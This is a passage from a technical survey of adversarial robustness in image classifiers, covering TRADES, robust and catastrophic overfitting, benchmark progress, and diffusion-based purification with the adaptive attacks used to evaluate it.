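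The natural error is the share of inputs that the model gets wrong without an attack. The boundary error is the share that it gets right without an attack but that a permitted change can push across the decision boundary. The top CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy, so its natural error is 6.32% and its boundary error is at least 19.97%.

Reducing natural error can increase robust error, and vice versa. In Zhang's example, each input is a number between 0 and 1, and the correct label switches every $\epsilon$. A classifier that follows the labels perfectly has no natural error, but its robust error is 100% because an attacker can push any input past a switch. A classifier that always answers "positive" has a natural error of 50%, and its robust error is also 50% because perturbing the input never changes its answer.

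TRADES, the training method that Zhang and colleagues built on this split, has one term for each kind of error. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, write it as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L(f_\theta(x),\,y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

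KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of class probabilities are, and is zero when they are identical. The first term rewards correct answers on clean pictures. The second penalises any difference between the model's outputs on a clean picture and on its attacked version, whether or not the clean answer is right.

The weight $\beta$ sets the balance between clean accuracy and stability. When $\beta$ is zero, TRADES is ordinary training. Raising $\beta$ pushes the decision boundary further from the training images, which lowers the boundary error but tends to raise the natural error. When $\beta$ is extremely large, the best solution approaches a model that assigns every input the same label, like the always-positive classifier.

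### Why adaptive attacks have not broken it

Adaptive attacks on preprocessing get a gradient through or around the filter. Adversarial training puts the defence entirely in the network's weights, so there is no filter for BPDA to replace and no randomness for EOT to average over. PGD with full knowledge of the weights is already an adaptive attack, and the network was trained against it at every step.

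Training also depends on informative gradients, because PGD needs them to find damaging perturbations. Mądry's CIFAR-10 network behaved as one would expect if its gradients were informative:

| Attack at 8/255 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| Seven-step PGD on an undefended network, transferred | 86.0% |
| Seven-step PGD on a separately trained copy, transferred | 64.2% |
| FGSM on the network itself | 56.1% |
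| Seven-step PGD on the network itself | 50.0% |
| Twenty-step PGD on the network itself | 45.8% |

Attacks on an adversarially trained network succeed more often as the attacker learns more about the network and takes more steps. When a defence masks gradients, transferred or one-step attacks often work better than direct, many-step ones. AutoAttack, which appeared three years after the network was published, lowered its accuracy under attack only to about 44%, whereas adaptive attacks lowered the accuracy of Guo's preprocessing defences from over 60% to zero.

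The evidence is stronger for very small networks, because researchers can calculate their robust accuracy exactly. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) does this for an adversarially trained network that reads handwritten digits. At an l-infinity budget of 0.1, the network's accuracy was 97.66% under PGD and its exact robust accuracy was 96.7%, so PGD overestimated its robustness by less than one percentage point. The calculation is infeasible for CIFAR-10 networks, where confidence rests on years of failed attempts to find much stronger attacks. The calculation also covers only the kind of perturbation that the network trained on.

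### Robust overfitting

Longer training rarely harms an ordinary network's performance on new pictures. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that it does harm adversarially trained networks. Accuracy on attacked test pictures peaks shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, and then declines. Accuracy on attacked training pictures keeps rising throughout. The table gives robust test accuracy under PGD:

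| Dataset and budget | Best during training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-10, l2, 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet, l-infinity, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The simplest remedy is early stopping. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training pictures, measured robust accuracy on them during training, and kept the best version of the network. With a smaller CIFAR-10 network, this gave 53.1% robust test accuracy, almost the same as the best version at any point in training (53.3%). They also tried penalising large weights, masking out part of each picture and blending pairs of pictures. Networks trained to the end with these techniques reached between 44.8% and 51.2%. Only extra data combined with early stopping clearly improved on early stopping alone, reaching 59.8%.

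These results changed how researchers read earlier progress. Most of the apparent advantage of TRADES over Mądry's method had come from stopping training early. TRADES had reported 56.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but Rice and colleagues got 57.7% from Mądry's method by stopping it early, with the same architecture and test attack. When they ran TRADES to the end of training, it fell to 49.4%.

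*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) calls robust overfitting a central failure of adversarial training and describes early stopping and weight averaging as partial remedies. Weight averaging, which uses a running average of the weights over many training steps as the final model, can help a great deal even with early stopping. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) reproduces benchmark results in which weight averaging raised the AutoAttack accuracy of multi-step adversarial training on CIFAR-10 from 44.33% to 50.49%, with the best checkpoint selected in both cases.

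*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) found severe overfitting at larger perturbation budgets and much less at 2/255. Researchers have suggested several causes, including memorisation of hard training examples, but have not agreed on one. Overfitting can also occur with a different training objective. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) reports it in a method that defends against shifts in the whole data distribution, mainly because the method does not account for statistical error in a finite training set.

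### Catastrophic overfitting

Every PGD step requires another gradient computation, so researchers have long wanted to train with the one-step FGSM attack instead. Early attempts produced networks that resisted FGSM but not PGD. Wong and colleagues traced many of these failures to a problem they called catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under PGD drops to zero within a couple of epochs, even on the training images, while accuracy under FGSM stays high. Robust overfitting is more gradual, also affects multi-step training, and leaves accuracy on attacked training images intact.

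They trained CIFAR-10 networks with several versions of the one-step attack and tested them with 50-step PGD at 8/255, restarted ten times:

| Attack during training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from the clean picture | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| The same, stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| One step of 8/255 from a random start | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| One step of 10/255 from a random start | 83.81% | 46.06% |
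| One step of 16/255 from a random start | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% |

Wong and colleagues think a lack of variety in the perturbations may explain the collapse. A full FGSM step from the clean image changes almost every value by exactly 8/255, up or down. The network never trains on smaller changes, so it may learn to resist only those at the edge of the budget. A random start adds variety. A step of 16/255 removes it again, because it moves every value to or past the edge, and projection brings any that overshoot back to the edge. PGD perturbations against collapsed networks did contain more intermediate values.

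The failure is easy to miss because the attack used in training no longer works and the loss looks normal. Wong and colleagues proposed running five-step PGD on one batch of training images after each epoch and stopping if accuracy suddenly drops. This check still needs a strong enough attack. Training had unintentionally produced gradient masking in one of Pan's collapsed networks, where accuracy under a three-step attack rose to 86% but a ten-step attack defeated the network.

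A random start does not always prevent the collapse. In the benchmark results that Pan reproduces, Wong's method averaged 43.09% accuracy under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 5.33 points between runs. Later remedies described in *SORA* (2026) include more randomness in the attack, extra penalties in the loss and step sizes that adapt during training. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that changing the norm used to construct the one-step attack prevented collapse at 8/255 in every configuration tested. With a noisy start and a term that encourages consistent outputs, this method reached 49.62% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10.

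To examine the collapse more closely, Pan saved the weights every 100 batches. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The running average of the weights kept a robust accuracy of 44–46% throughout. Pan then interpolated linearly from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. Along this line, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, but the network lost 69–77% of its robustness. Minimising the loss therefore does almost nothing to return the network to the robust weights.

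Pan's remedy resets the weights to their running average whenever robust accuracy on held-out images falls more than eight percentage points below its best. Combined with a stronger one-step method, it gave 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, about the same as multi-step training with weight averaging. None of the four runs with the reset collapsed, whereas half of the runs without it did.

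There is little evidence for the reset itself. It was triggered in only one of the four runs, and Pan notes that four successes are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. With a threshold of ten points instead of eight, that one run reset the weights an epoch too late and finished with 7.94% accuracy. The reset also fails with plain FGSM training, where the average eventually loses its robustness too.

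### Robust accuracy from 2017 to 2026

Progress is easiest to track on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where AutoAttack gives a common measure. Mądry's network has a robust accuracy of about 44%. By 2023, Wang and colleagues had reached 70.69% and Peng and colleagues about 71%. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71% in 2024. Much of the improvement came from larger networks and extra training images. Debenedetti and colleagues trained 320 models and found that synthetic data, the choice of loss and model size best predicted robust accuracy.

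MeanSparse, also from 2024, modifies an already trained network by suppressing small variations in its internal features. Bunzel still lists it as the most robust CIFAR-10 model, using its score of 75.28% from before the BPDA evaluation, which lowered it to 73.10%. With that correction, Bartoldson's network was first on RobustBench as of April 2026. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) also ranks Bartoldson's network first, and it ranks Wang's fifth. As with preprocessing, the part that BPDA exposed was an added component.

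The best networks are much more robust than the typical one. Across the 98 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models in Bunzel's comparison, robust accuracy averages 53.44%. For 30 ImageNet models at 4/255, the average is 46.69%.

Progress on ImageNet has also been large. The public network that Rice and colleagues studied in 2020 had 37.3% robust accuracy at its best, under PGD. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, give figures for four newer networks on a sample of 1,000 ImageNet pictures, also at 4/255:

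| Network | Clean accuracy | 100-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 46.5% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.7% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 61.7% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | 79.7% | 63.9% | 62.3% |

Accuracy under AutoAttack is only 1.6 to 4.3 points lower than under PGD, so these networks show little sign of masked gradients. Bunzel lists a version of Swin-L with MeanSparse at 62.12% on the full benchmark, but the CIFAR-10 correction is a reason for caution about that figure.

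### Robust networks and human categories

A network that ignores imperceptible changes behaves more like a person in that respect, and earlier studies found other similarities between adversarially trained networks and biological vision. Reznik and colleagues used the four networks in the table above to test whether the similarity extends to how people categorise pictures.

They searched for pictures on which two of the classifiers confidently disagreed. An evolutionary algorithm adjusted the input to the image generator BigGAN until one classifier gave a high probability to, say, "lion" and the other to "golden retriever". This produced 1,008 pictures covering eight classes. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten judging each picture.

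People mostly agreed with one another, and the majority choice of the other nine participants matched an individual's choice 85.0–86.8% of the time. On pictures designed to make it disagree with another network, each network matched people's choices 48.6–51.3% of the time, about chance. The networks' agreement with people stayed near chance even for pictures on which all ten people gave the same answer.

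The chance-level result is less striking than it sounds because of the design. The two networks always disagree, so exactly one of them matches each person's choice, and the average across the four networks has to be close to 50%. A single network could still have scored much higher than the others. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed one network's predictions, that network scored 85.5–87.9%. None of the real networks came close to that score, so none has categories like a person's.

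Networks that were not used to design a picture give a better estimate of the gap between classifiers and people. Reznik and colleagues tested 17 other robust classifiers from RobustBench on all the pictures. On average, these agreed with an individual participant 67.3% of the time, compared with 81.3% agreement between two participants. More robust models did not agree with people significantly more often. Because the pictures were ones that divide robust classifiers, disagreement on ordinary photographs is probably smaller.

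The training objective may explain this, because it requires stable answers within a small distance of the training pictures. It does not directly constrain answers on pictures further away, where people can still often tell a lion from a retriever. A higher score at 4/255 is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned the categories people use.

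## Diffusion purification: how noise and denoising remove a perturbation

Purification rebuilds each picture with a generative model, which has learned from many examples what ordinary pictures look like. Researchers tried several other kinds before turning to diffusion models.

### Earlier purifiers

- MagNet (2017) passed each picture through an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and rebuilds it.
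- PixelDefend (2018) used a model that predicts each pixel from the ones before it, and replaced improbable pixel values with more probable ones nearby.
- Defense-GAN (2018) used a generative adversarial network (GAN), which turns random numbers into pictures. It searched for the numbers that gave the closest match to the input and passed that match to the classifier.
- Energy-based purifiers used a network that assigns a low "energy" to realistic pictures, and moved the input towards lower energy in many small, partly random steps.

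*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) compared several of these defences on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255. An adaptive attack combining BPDA and EOT left PixelDefend with 9% accuracy and an energy-based purifier with 54.9%. Nie and colleagues mostly blame the generative models, because GANs tend to leave out some kinds of image and energy-based models produce poor ones. They also suspect that the purifiers lack suitable randomness.

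A purifier can also reproduce its input too accurately. Nie's team put a modern autoencoder in front of a classifier that detects glasses in photographs of faces. Clean accuracy was 99.43% and robust accuracy was zero, probably because the autoencoder reproduced the perturbation along with the face. Diffusion models can destroy some of the detail before restoring it.

### DiffPure step by step

A diffusion model trains on pictures with known amounts of added noise and learns to predict that noise. To generate a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. DiffPure, introduced by Nie and colleagues, instead starts from the input with some noise added.

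**Adding noise.** Write $x_a$ for the attacked picture and $\epsilon$ for random noise, drawn separately for each colour value from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. DiffPure computes

$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\,x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\,\epsilon$$

As the noise level $t^*$ rises from 0 to 1, $\alpha$ falls from 1, where the picture is unchanged, to almost 0, where only noise remains.

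**Removing it.** The full range from 0 to 1 has 1,000 steps, so a noise level of 0.1 takes 100 steps to undo. Going from step $i$ to step $i-1$, the model computes

$$x_{i-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\beta_i}}\left(x_i - \frac{\beta_i}{\sqrt{1-\alpha_i}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_i, i)\right) + \sqrt{\beta_i}\,z_i$$

Here $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's prediction of the noise, $\beta_i$ is a small constant that sets the step size, and $z_i$ is fresh random noise. Each step removes some of the predicted noise and adds a smaller amount of fresh noise.

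**Classifying.** The result goes to an ordinary classifier. DiffPure makes no assumption about the attack, except in the choice of $t^*$.

### Noise brings clean and attacked pictures together

Nie and colleagues prove two theorems about this procedure. One concerns the distribution of clean pictures after noise up to level $t$, written $p_t$, and the corresponding distribution of attacked pictures, $q_t$:

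$$\frac{\partial D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_t \,\|\, q_t)}{\partial t} \le 0$$

The KL divergence between the distributions of clean and attacked images falls as noise is added to both, and stops falling only if the distributions become identical. With enough noise, a typical attacked image is statistically similar to a typical clean image with the same amount of noise, which the diffusion model is trained to denoise.

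Suppose a pixel's red value is 128 and the attacker raises it to 136, the most that a budget of 8/255 allows. Diffusion models usually rescale colour values to between −1 and 1, so one unit is 127.5 brightness steps. On the standard noise schedule, $\alpha(0.1)$ is about 0.896. Multiplying by $\sqrt{0.896}$ reduces the attacker's change from 8 steps to 7.6. The noise has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.104} \approx 0.322$, or 41 steps, which is over five times as large. Someone who saw only the noisy value and had to guess whether it had started at 128 or 136 would be right about 54% of the time.

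But an attacker can change all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture in a coordinated pattern, while the noise on each value is independent and largely averages out. Measured along the attacker's pattern, the shift is $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55$ times larger relative to the noise than for a single value, or about ten standard deviations. Anyone who knew the clean picture and the pattern could still detect the attack almost every time. The denoising network has access to neither, but the noise has not erased the perturbation. The theorem guarantees only that the distributions get closer, not that they are close at $t^* = 0.1$.

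### Noise can also take the picture further away

The other theorem limits the distance between the clean picture $x$ and the purified picture $\hat{x}$. With probability at least $1-\eta$,

$$\|\hat{x} - x\| \le \|\delta\| + \sqrt{e^{2\gamma(t^*)}-1}\;C_\eta + \gamma(t^*)\,C_s$$

The first term is the size of the perturbation. The second comes from the random noise, where the constant $C_\eta$ grows with the number of pixels. The third comes from the network's corrections, which the theorem assumes never exceed a fixed size set by $C_s$. The second and third terms grow with $t^*$ because $\gamma$ does.

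This is an upper limit, so the distance may grow but need not. It is also loose. For a CIFAR-10 picture at $t^* = 0.1$, with colour values between 0 and 1, the first term is at most 1.7, while the second is already about 14 at 95% probability. Li, Sun and colleagues point out in *ADBM* (2024) that the limit never drops below the size of the original perturbation, so it cannot be used to show that purification removes anything.

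### Choosing the noise level

Together, the theorems describe a trade-off in how much noise to add. Too little leaves the perturbation intact, and too much destroys the features that distinguish the classes. A diffusion model given a very noisy picture of a dog will still produce a realistic picture, but possibly of a frog.

Nie and colleagues set the noise level separately for each dataset and attack. The last column below follows from the standard schedule.

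| Test | Noise level $t^*$ | Picture multiplied by | Noise, in brightness steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l2 budget of 0.5 | 0.075 | 0.97 | 32 |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity, 8/255 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 41 |
| CIFAR-10, several kinds of attack | 0.125 | 0.92 | 50 |
| ImageNet, l-infinity, 4/255 | 0.15 | 0.89 | 59 |
| Faces, l-infinity, 16/255 | 0.4 | 0.44 | 114 |

The face classifier tolerates far more noise, probably because glasses are large and the diffusion model was trained on faces. ImageNet images receive more noise than CIFAR-10 images despite their smaller perturbation budget. Neighbouring pixels share more information in larger images, so the content should survive more noise.

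A defender has to choose $t^*$ before seeing the attack, so the row for several kinds of attack is the most realistic for CIFAR-10. The best value also depends on how the defence is tested. In Nie's experiments, clean accuracy fell steadily as $t^*$ rose, while robust accuracy rose and then fell. Li and colleagues used a stronger attack and found that robust accuracy kept rising with $t^*$ over the range they tried.

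### Giving each picture or region its own noise

A single noise level does not suit every image. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows a CIFAR-10 image of a dog that the classifier labels "frog" after 100 noise steps but "dog" after 60, and another image for which 100 steps are too few.

Their method, SSNI, estimates how unusual a picture is and sets the noise accordingly. It uses the score, $\nabla_x \log p(x)$, which is the direction in which a small change would make the picture more probable. The score tends to be small for ordinary pictures and large for improbable ones, and on CIFAR-10 its size rose steadily with the perturbation budget. SSNI calculates

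$$t(x) = f\big(\|s_\theta(x)\|,\; t^*\big)$$

where $s_\theta$ is a network's estimate of the score and $f$ raises or lowers the usual noise level. Clean pictures therefore lose less detail. Sun and colleagues report higher clean and robust accuracy, but the rule also gives an informed attacker something new to exploit: a perturbation that keeps the score small will receive less noise.

Pei, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Divide and Conquer*, vary the strength of the noise across an image. They assume that a perturbation does most of its damage where the classifier responds most strongly. They find those regions from the activations in the classifier's layers, then add strong noise there and weak noise elsewhere.

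An ordinary diffusion model expects the same amount of noise everywhere, so denoising takes two stages. First, the model fills in the strongly noised regions, using a copy of the input with matching noise for the surroundings. (The formula printed in the paper swaps the two regions.) Then, once the noise is equal everywhere, ordinary denoising finishes the picture. Filled-in regions at first matched the texture around them but not the meaning, so each filling-in step also adds noise back and removes it again to blend them in. A weakness of the method is that it chooses the regions by running the classifier on the attacked picture, so the attacker can influence where the strong noise goes.

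### Using the input as a guide

Another way to use more noise without losing the content is to keep pulling the reconstruction towards the input. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification*, introduced this in a purifier called GDMP. Each denoising step also moves the picture in the direction

$$-s\,\nabla_{x_t} D(x_t,\, x_{a,t})$$

where $x_{a,t}$ is the attacked picture with the same amount of noise, $D$ measures how different the two are, and $s$ sets the strength of the pull. The attacked picture differs little from the clean one, so staying near it should preserve the content. GDMP also purifies the picture several times with moderate noise, to catch what earlier rounds missed. Lee and Kim describe four rounds, each with 36 steps of adding noise and 36 of removing it.

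The guide contains the perturbation, and Wang and colleagues warn that guidance that is too strong will restore it. The right strength seems hard to find. When Li and colleagues tested guided purification with full gradients, its robust accuracy was 22.07%, about half that of unguided DiffPure.

In *MimicDiffusion*, Song and Lai (2023) try to keep the perturbation out of the guidance. Their purifier starts from pure noise and uses the attacked picture only as a guide. They also replace squared (l2) distance with l1 distance, the sum of absolute differences, because the l2 pull on each colour value is proportional to the gap between the reconstruction and the attacked picture, and so always includes the perturbation. The l1 pull depends only on the direction of that gap.

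If the reconstruction currently has a value of 170 at the pixel that the attacker raised from 128 to 136, the attacked value pulls it down with the same force as the clean value would, so the perturbation has no effect on the guidance. But if the reconstruction is at 132, the attacked value pulls it up, whereas the clean value would pull it down.

MimicDiffusion therefore applies guidance only in the middle of the process, when between 50% and 20% of the steps remain. It also compares enlarged versions of the two pictures, because Song and Lai expect enlargement to push small gaps above the size of the perturbation. This part of the argument is weak because they use bicubic interpolation, which computes each new pixel as a weighted average of nearby old ones and so does little to widen the gap at any single pixel.

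Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *NADD*, also combine heavy noise with guidance. Relative to the picture, the noise in their main CIFAR-10 setting is about 47 times as strong as DiffPure's at $t^* = 0.1$. NADD mixes each denoising step with a pull towards a target, which is the input plus a random shift whose length lies between a minimum and a maximum. Nguyen and colleagues call this a ring and intend it to keep the result near the input but not exactly on it. NADD can also add fresh noise at each step.

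The pull weakens as the noise falls and stops completely before the end. Without that stop, robust accuracy was close to zero. The ring alone apparently does not keep the perturbation out, which makes sense because a random shift in 3,072 dimensions is almost always nearly perpendicular to the perturbation. In the best setting for l-infinity attacks, guidance stopped when the noise was still somewhat stronger than DiffPure's starting level. The model then finished without guidance, much as it does in DiffPure.

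### Training the purifier on attacked pictures

All these methods use a diffusion model trained without attacked pictures. Li and colleagues instead fine-tune the model to turn noisy attacked pictures into clean ones, and call the result an adversarial diffusion bridge model (ADBM).

During training, the model sees pictures of the form

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon + c_t\,\delta, \qquad c_t = \frac{\alpha_{T}\,(1-\alpha_t)}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,(1-\alpha_{T})}$$

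where $T$ is the step at which denoising starts. At that point, $c_T = \sqrt{\alpha_T}$, so the picture contains the full perturbation that the forward process leaves in it. At the end, $c_0 = 0$ and the perturbation is gone. The network learns to predict the noise together with a share of the perturbation, so it removes both.

Li and colleagues create the perturbations by running three-step PGD through the purifier and a fixed classifier, which amounts to adversarial training of the purifier. Fine-tuning takes about a tenth as many steps as training the original diffusion model. ADBM loses some of the independence from the classifier that makes purification attractive, though a purifier trained with one classifier also worked about as well with others. On CIFAR-10, its robust accuracy averaged a moderate 4.4 points above DiffPure's across three norms, two of which were not used in training.

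Li and colleagues prove that the expected squared distance between the purified and clean pictures is at most a constant times the training loss, so a loss of zero would mean perfect recovery. But the loss can't reach zero, because many clean pictures could have produced the same noisy one.

### Purified pictures lie further from the clean ones

Yuezhang and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, found that purification moves attacked pictures further from the clean ones, contrary to the usual explanation that it removes the perturbation and returns something close to the clean picture. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the average l2 distance from the clean pictures rose from 1.08 before purification to 3.64 afterwards. The largest change to any colour value grew from 8 brightness steps to about 81. A measure of visual similarity, where 1 means identical, fell from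 0.965 to 0.796.

The result held on ImageNet, across several attacks and denoising methods, and even when uniform random noise replaced the attack. Purification brought the distribution of attacked pictures closer to that of clean ones, as the theorem about distributions suggests. But across purifiers and noise levels, a closer match did not reliably coincide with higher robustness.

To see what else might explain the robustness, Yuezhang and Wei separated the effect of the input from that of the purifier's random noise. They took many slightly altered copies of a picture, at an average distance of 1.00 from their centre. Purifying every copy with the same noise reduced the average distance to 0.24. When they instead purified a single picture many times with fresh noise, the results had an average distance of 3.28 from their centre. The noise contributed about 170 times as much variance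 to the output as the small changes to the input did.

Purification changes a picture a lot, but if the clean and attacked versions receive the same noise, they come out almost the same. If the classifier gets the purified clean picture right, it will probably get the purified attacked one right too. The large change does limited harm because its direction is mostly random, whereas the attacker aims a much smaller change at a weakness in the classifier. Accuracy on clean pictures was still about 86% with 100 steps of noise.

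How much purification shrinks a small random change to the input predicts how much robustness remains when the attacker knows the purifier's random numbers. The table gives the share of the change that survives purification and the accuracy under PGD at 8/255 with the noise fixed. "Denoising only" skips the step that adds noise to the input.

| Steps | Change remaining, DiffPure | Accuracy | Change remaining, denoising only | Accuracy |
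|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55.2% | 0.1% | 46.1% | 0.6% |
| 20 | 42.0% | 1.0% | 35.5% | 3.5% |
| 50 | 29.9% | 8.6% | 24.8% | 18.5% |
| 100 | 23.1% | 23.7% | 19.5% | 34.9% |
| 150 | 20.1% | 35.3% | 17.7% | 43.0% |

At 100 steps, DiffPure reduces a typical perturbation to under a quarter of its size, roughly as if the attacker's limit had fallen from 8/255 to 2/255. Yuezhang and Wei measured how large a perturbation the undefended classifier can withstand, and from that predicted 26.0% accuracy for DiffPure, close to the actual 23.7%. For denoising alone, they predicted 40.9% and the actual accuracy was 34.9%. They measured the shrinkage on random perturbations, but an attacker can search for ones that shrink less.

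The results in the "denoising only" columns are hard to reconcile with the idea that added noise washes out the perturbation. With the noise fixed, the system was more robust when the noising step was skipped. This is because, in the forward formula, giving two images the same noise only multiplies their difference by $\sqrt{\alpha}$, or about 0.95 at $t^* = 0.1$. Nearly all the shrinking happens during denoising.

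Denoising shrinks differences because the network pushes nearby pictures towards the same more probable ones. Yuezhang and Wei illustrate this with data that follow a bell curve. A step of size $h$ towards more probable values multiplies the distance between two points by

$$1 - \frac{h}{\sigma^2}$$

in a direction where the data have variance $\sigma^2$. If $h$ is 0.01, a direction with variance 0.02 shrinks by half, while one with variance 1 shrinks by 1%. Natural pictures vary widely in some ways, such as pose and lighting, and very little in others, such as pixel-level static. Purification strongly suppresses changes that look like static and mostly preserves those that resemble natural variation.

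Fresh noise provides the rest of the measured robustness. An attacker who does not know the defender's random numbers has to optimise against different ones. Even with EOT, the resulting perturbation had a correlation of only 0.17 with the one PGD found using the defender's noise. Fixing the noise lowered accuracy under PGD from 71.9% to 23.7%. Real attackers cannot know the noise in advance, so the 23.7% figure shows the effect of shrinking alone, not the defence's accuracy in use.

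Shrinking also helps explain why guidance can weaken the defence. Denoising protects the classifier by making the output depend less on small details of the input, and guidance restores some of that dependence by pulling the output towards the attacked picture.

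## How much robustness purification gives against an informed attacker

An attacker who knows about a purifier wants the gradient of the whole system, from the classifier's output back to the input image. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure runs its denoising network about 100 times per image, so this gradient takes a lot of computation and is easy to get wrong. Since 2022, researchers have repeatedly lowered DiffPure's measured robust accuracy, partly by computing better gradients and partly by changing what counts as a successful attack.

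### Better gradients

Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure with AutoAttack on 512 CIFAR-10 images, averaging gradients over 20 random draws. They reported 70.64% robust accuracy at an l-infinity budget of 8/255. The best adversarially trained network of the same architecture in their comparison reached 65.24%, so purification seemed more robust than adversarial training.

The weak point was the gradient. Ordinary backpropagation stores every step's intermediate results, which took too much memory for 100 denoising steps. Nie's team instead used the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second equation backwards through the process and needs very little memory. The method is exact in theory, but in practice it relies on a numerical solver, which introduces errors.

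Lee and Kim's attacker instead removes the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps and differentiates this shorter process directly. Under PGD with EOT, DiffPure's accuracy was 74.38% with adjoint gradients and 46.84% with gradients from the shorter process. AutoAttack with these better gradients still left accuracy at 63.60%. The original figure was too high because it relied on adjoint gradients and on AutoAttack, which is a poor test of randomised defences.

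GDMP, the guided purifier, lost even more accuracy, falling from 75.59% under BPDA, which does not differentiate the purifier, to 24.06% under Lee and Kim's attack. DISCO, a purifier that does not use diffusion, fell from 47.18% to zero.

Li and colleagues then computed the full gradient by recalculating intermediate results instead of storing them. They measured a robust accuracy of 45.83% for DiffPure. They compared this with 71.29% from the original paper and 51.13% from Lee and Kim, though both of those figures are for a larger classifier. Doubling the number of attack steps or random draws changed the result by less than half a percentage point.

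Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, measured DiffPure's robust accuracy at 55.96% with 20 attack steps and 48.93% with 200 steps and twice as many draws per step. Three groups using different code have therefore measured between about 46% and 49% for DiffPure when the attack runs long enough. That is below the 53.44% average for the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks in Bunzel's comparison.

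On ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 4/255, Nie's team reported robust accuracy between 40.93% and 44.39%, depending on the classifier. Liu's team trained its own ImageNet diffusion model and measured 46.92% under the short attack and 35.31% under the long one.

### What happens when the attacker knows the noise

Liu and colleagues wanted to know how much of the remaining robustness comes from removing perturbations and how much from the attacker's ignorance of the random numbers. They gave the attacker some or all of the noise that the purifier would use:

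| Noise the attacker knows | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 47.27% |
| The noise added to the input | 45.41% |
| The noise added during denoising | 35.25% |
| Both | 16.80% |

These figures come from a smaller diffusion model run in the same way as DiffPure, so 16.80% is not a new score for the original DiffPure. Knowing only the input noise barely helps the attacker, although that noise is usually thought to be the main reason purification works. Liu's team also tested a version with deterministic denoising steps, which left the input noise as the only source of randomness. This version lost almost all its robustness once the attacker knew that noise.

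Nie's team had already found that DiffPure's robust accuracy was 70.64% with random denoising but 39.86% with deterministic denoising, although the deterministic version had slightly higher clean accuracy. Both versions add random noise to the input. The team suggested that deterministic denoising is easier to attack.

In later tests, the gap between random and deterministic denoising shrank from 31 points to about five. Liu's team measured 47.27% for random denoising and 42.19% for deterministic, and Li's team measured 45.83% and 41.21%. The models differ somewhat, but the deterministic figure has hardly changed since 2022, while the random one has fallen by more than 20 points, so most of the apparent advantage of random denoising came from earlier attacks that handled the randomness badly.

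### Real protection or gradient masking?

Yuezhang and Wei divide a purifier's measured robustness into two parts:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \text{accuracy with the noise known} + \text{gain from unknown noise}$$

They count the 23.7% accuracy that their CIFAR-10 model kept with the noise fixed as genuine robustness. Unknown noise raised accuracy by about 36 points, to 59.3%, under PGD with EOT, and they attribute that gain to gradient masking. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 63.7% to 29.5% when they fixed the noise. The ImageNet attack used BPDA, which approximates the purifier's gradient, so both figures are probably too high.

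Yuezhang and Wei base their case on a mismatch between EOT, which averages over many draws of the noise, and the purifier, which then uses a single new draw. They compare this to a transfer attack, in which the attacker prepares a perturbation on one model and uses it on another. When they prepared perturbations for one fixed draw and tested them on a different one, accuracy was 77.4%. The best perturbations for two draws had a correlation of only 0.08, and the correlation for EOT's perturbations was little higher, at 0.17.

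They also offer a geometric reason why the correlation matters. Near a typical picture, a perturbation fools the classifier if it goes far enough in one particular direction. A perturbation that is only weakly aligned with this direction uses most of its budget on components that make little difference. Accuracy was lower under their better-aligned attacks, as this account predicts. But none of the attacks had a correlation between 0.2 and 1, so the prediction is untested over most of the range.

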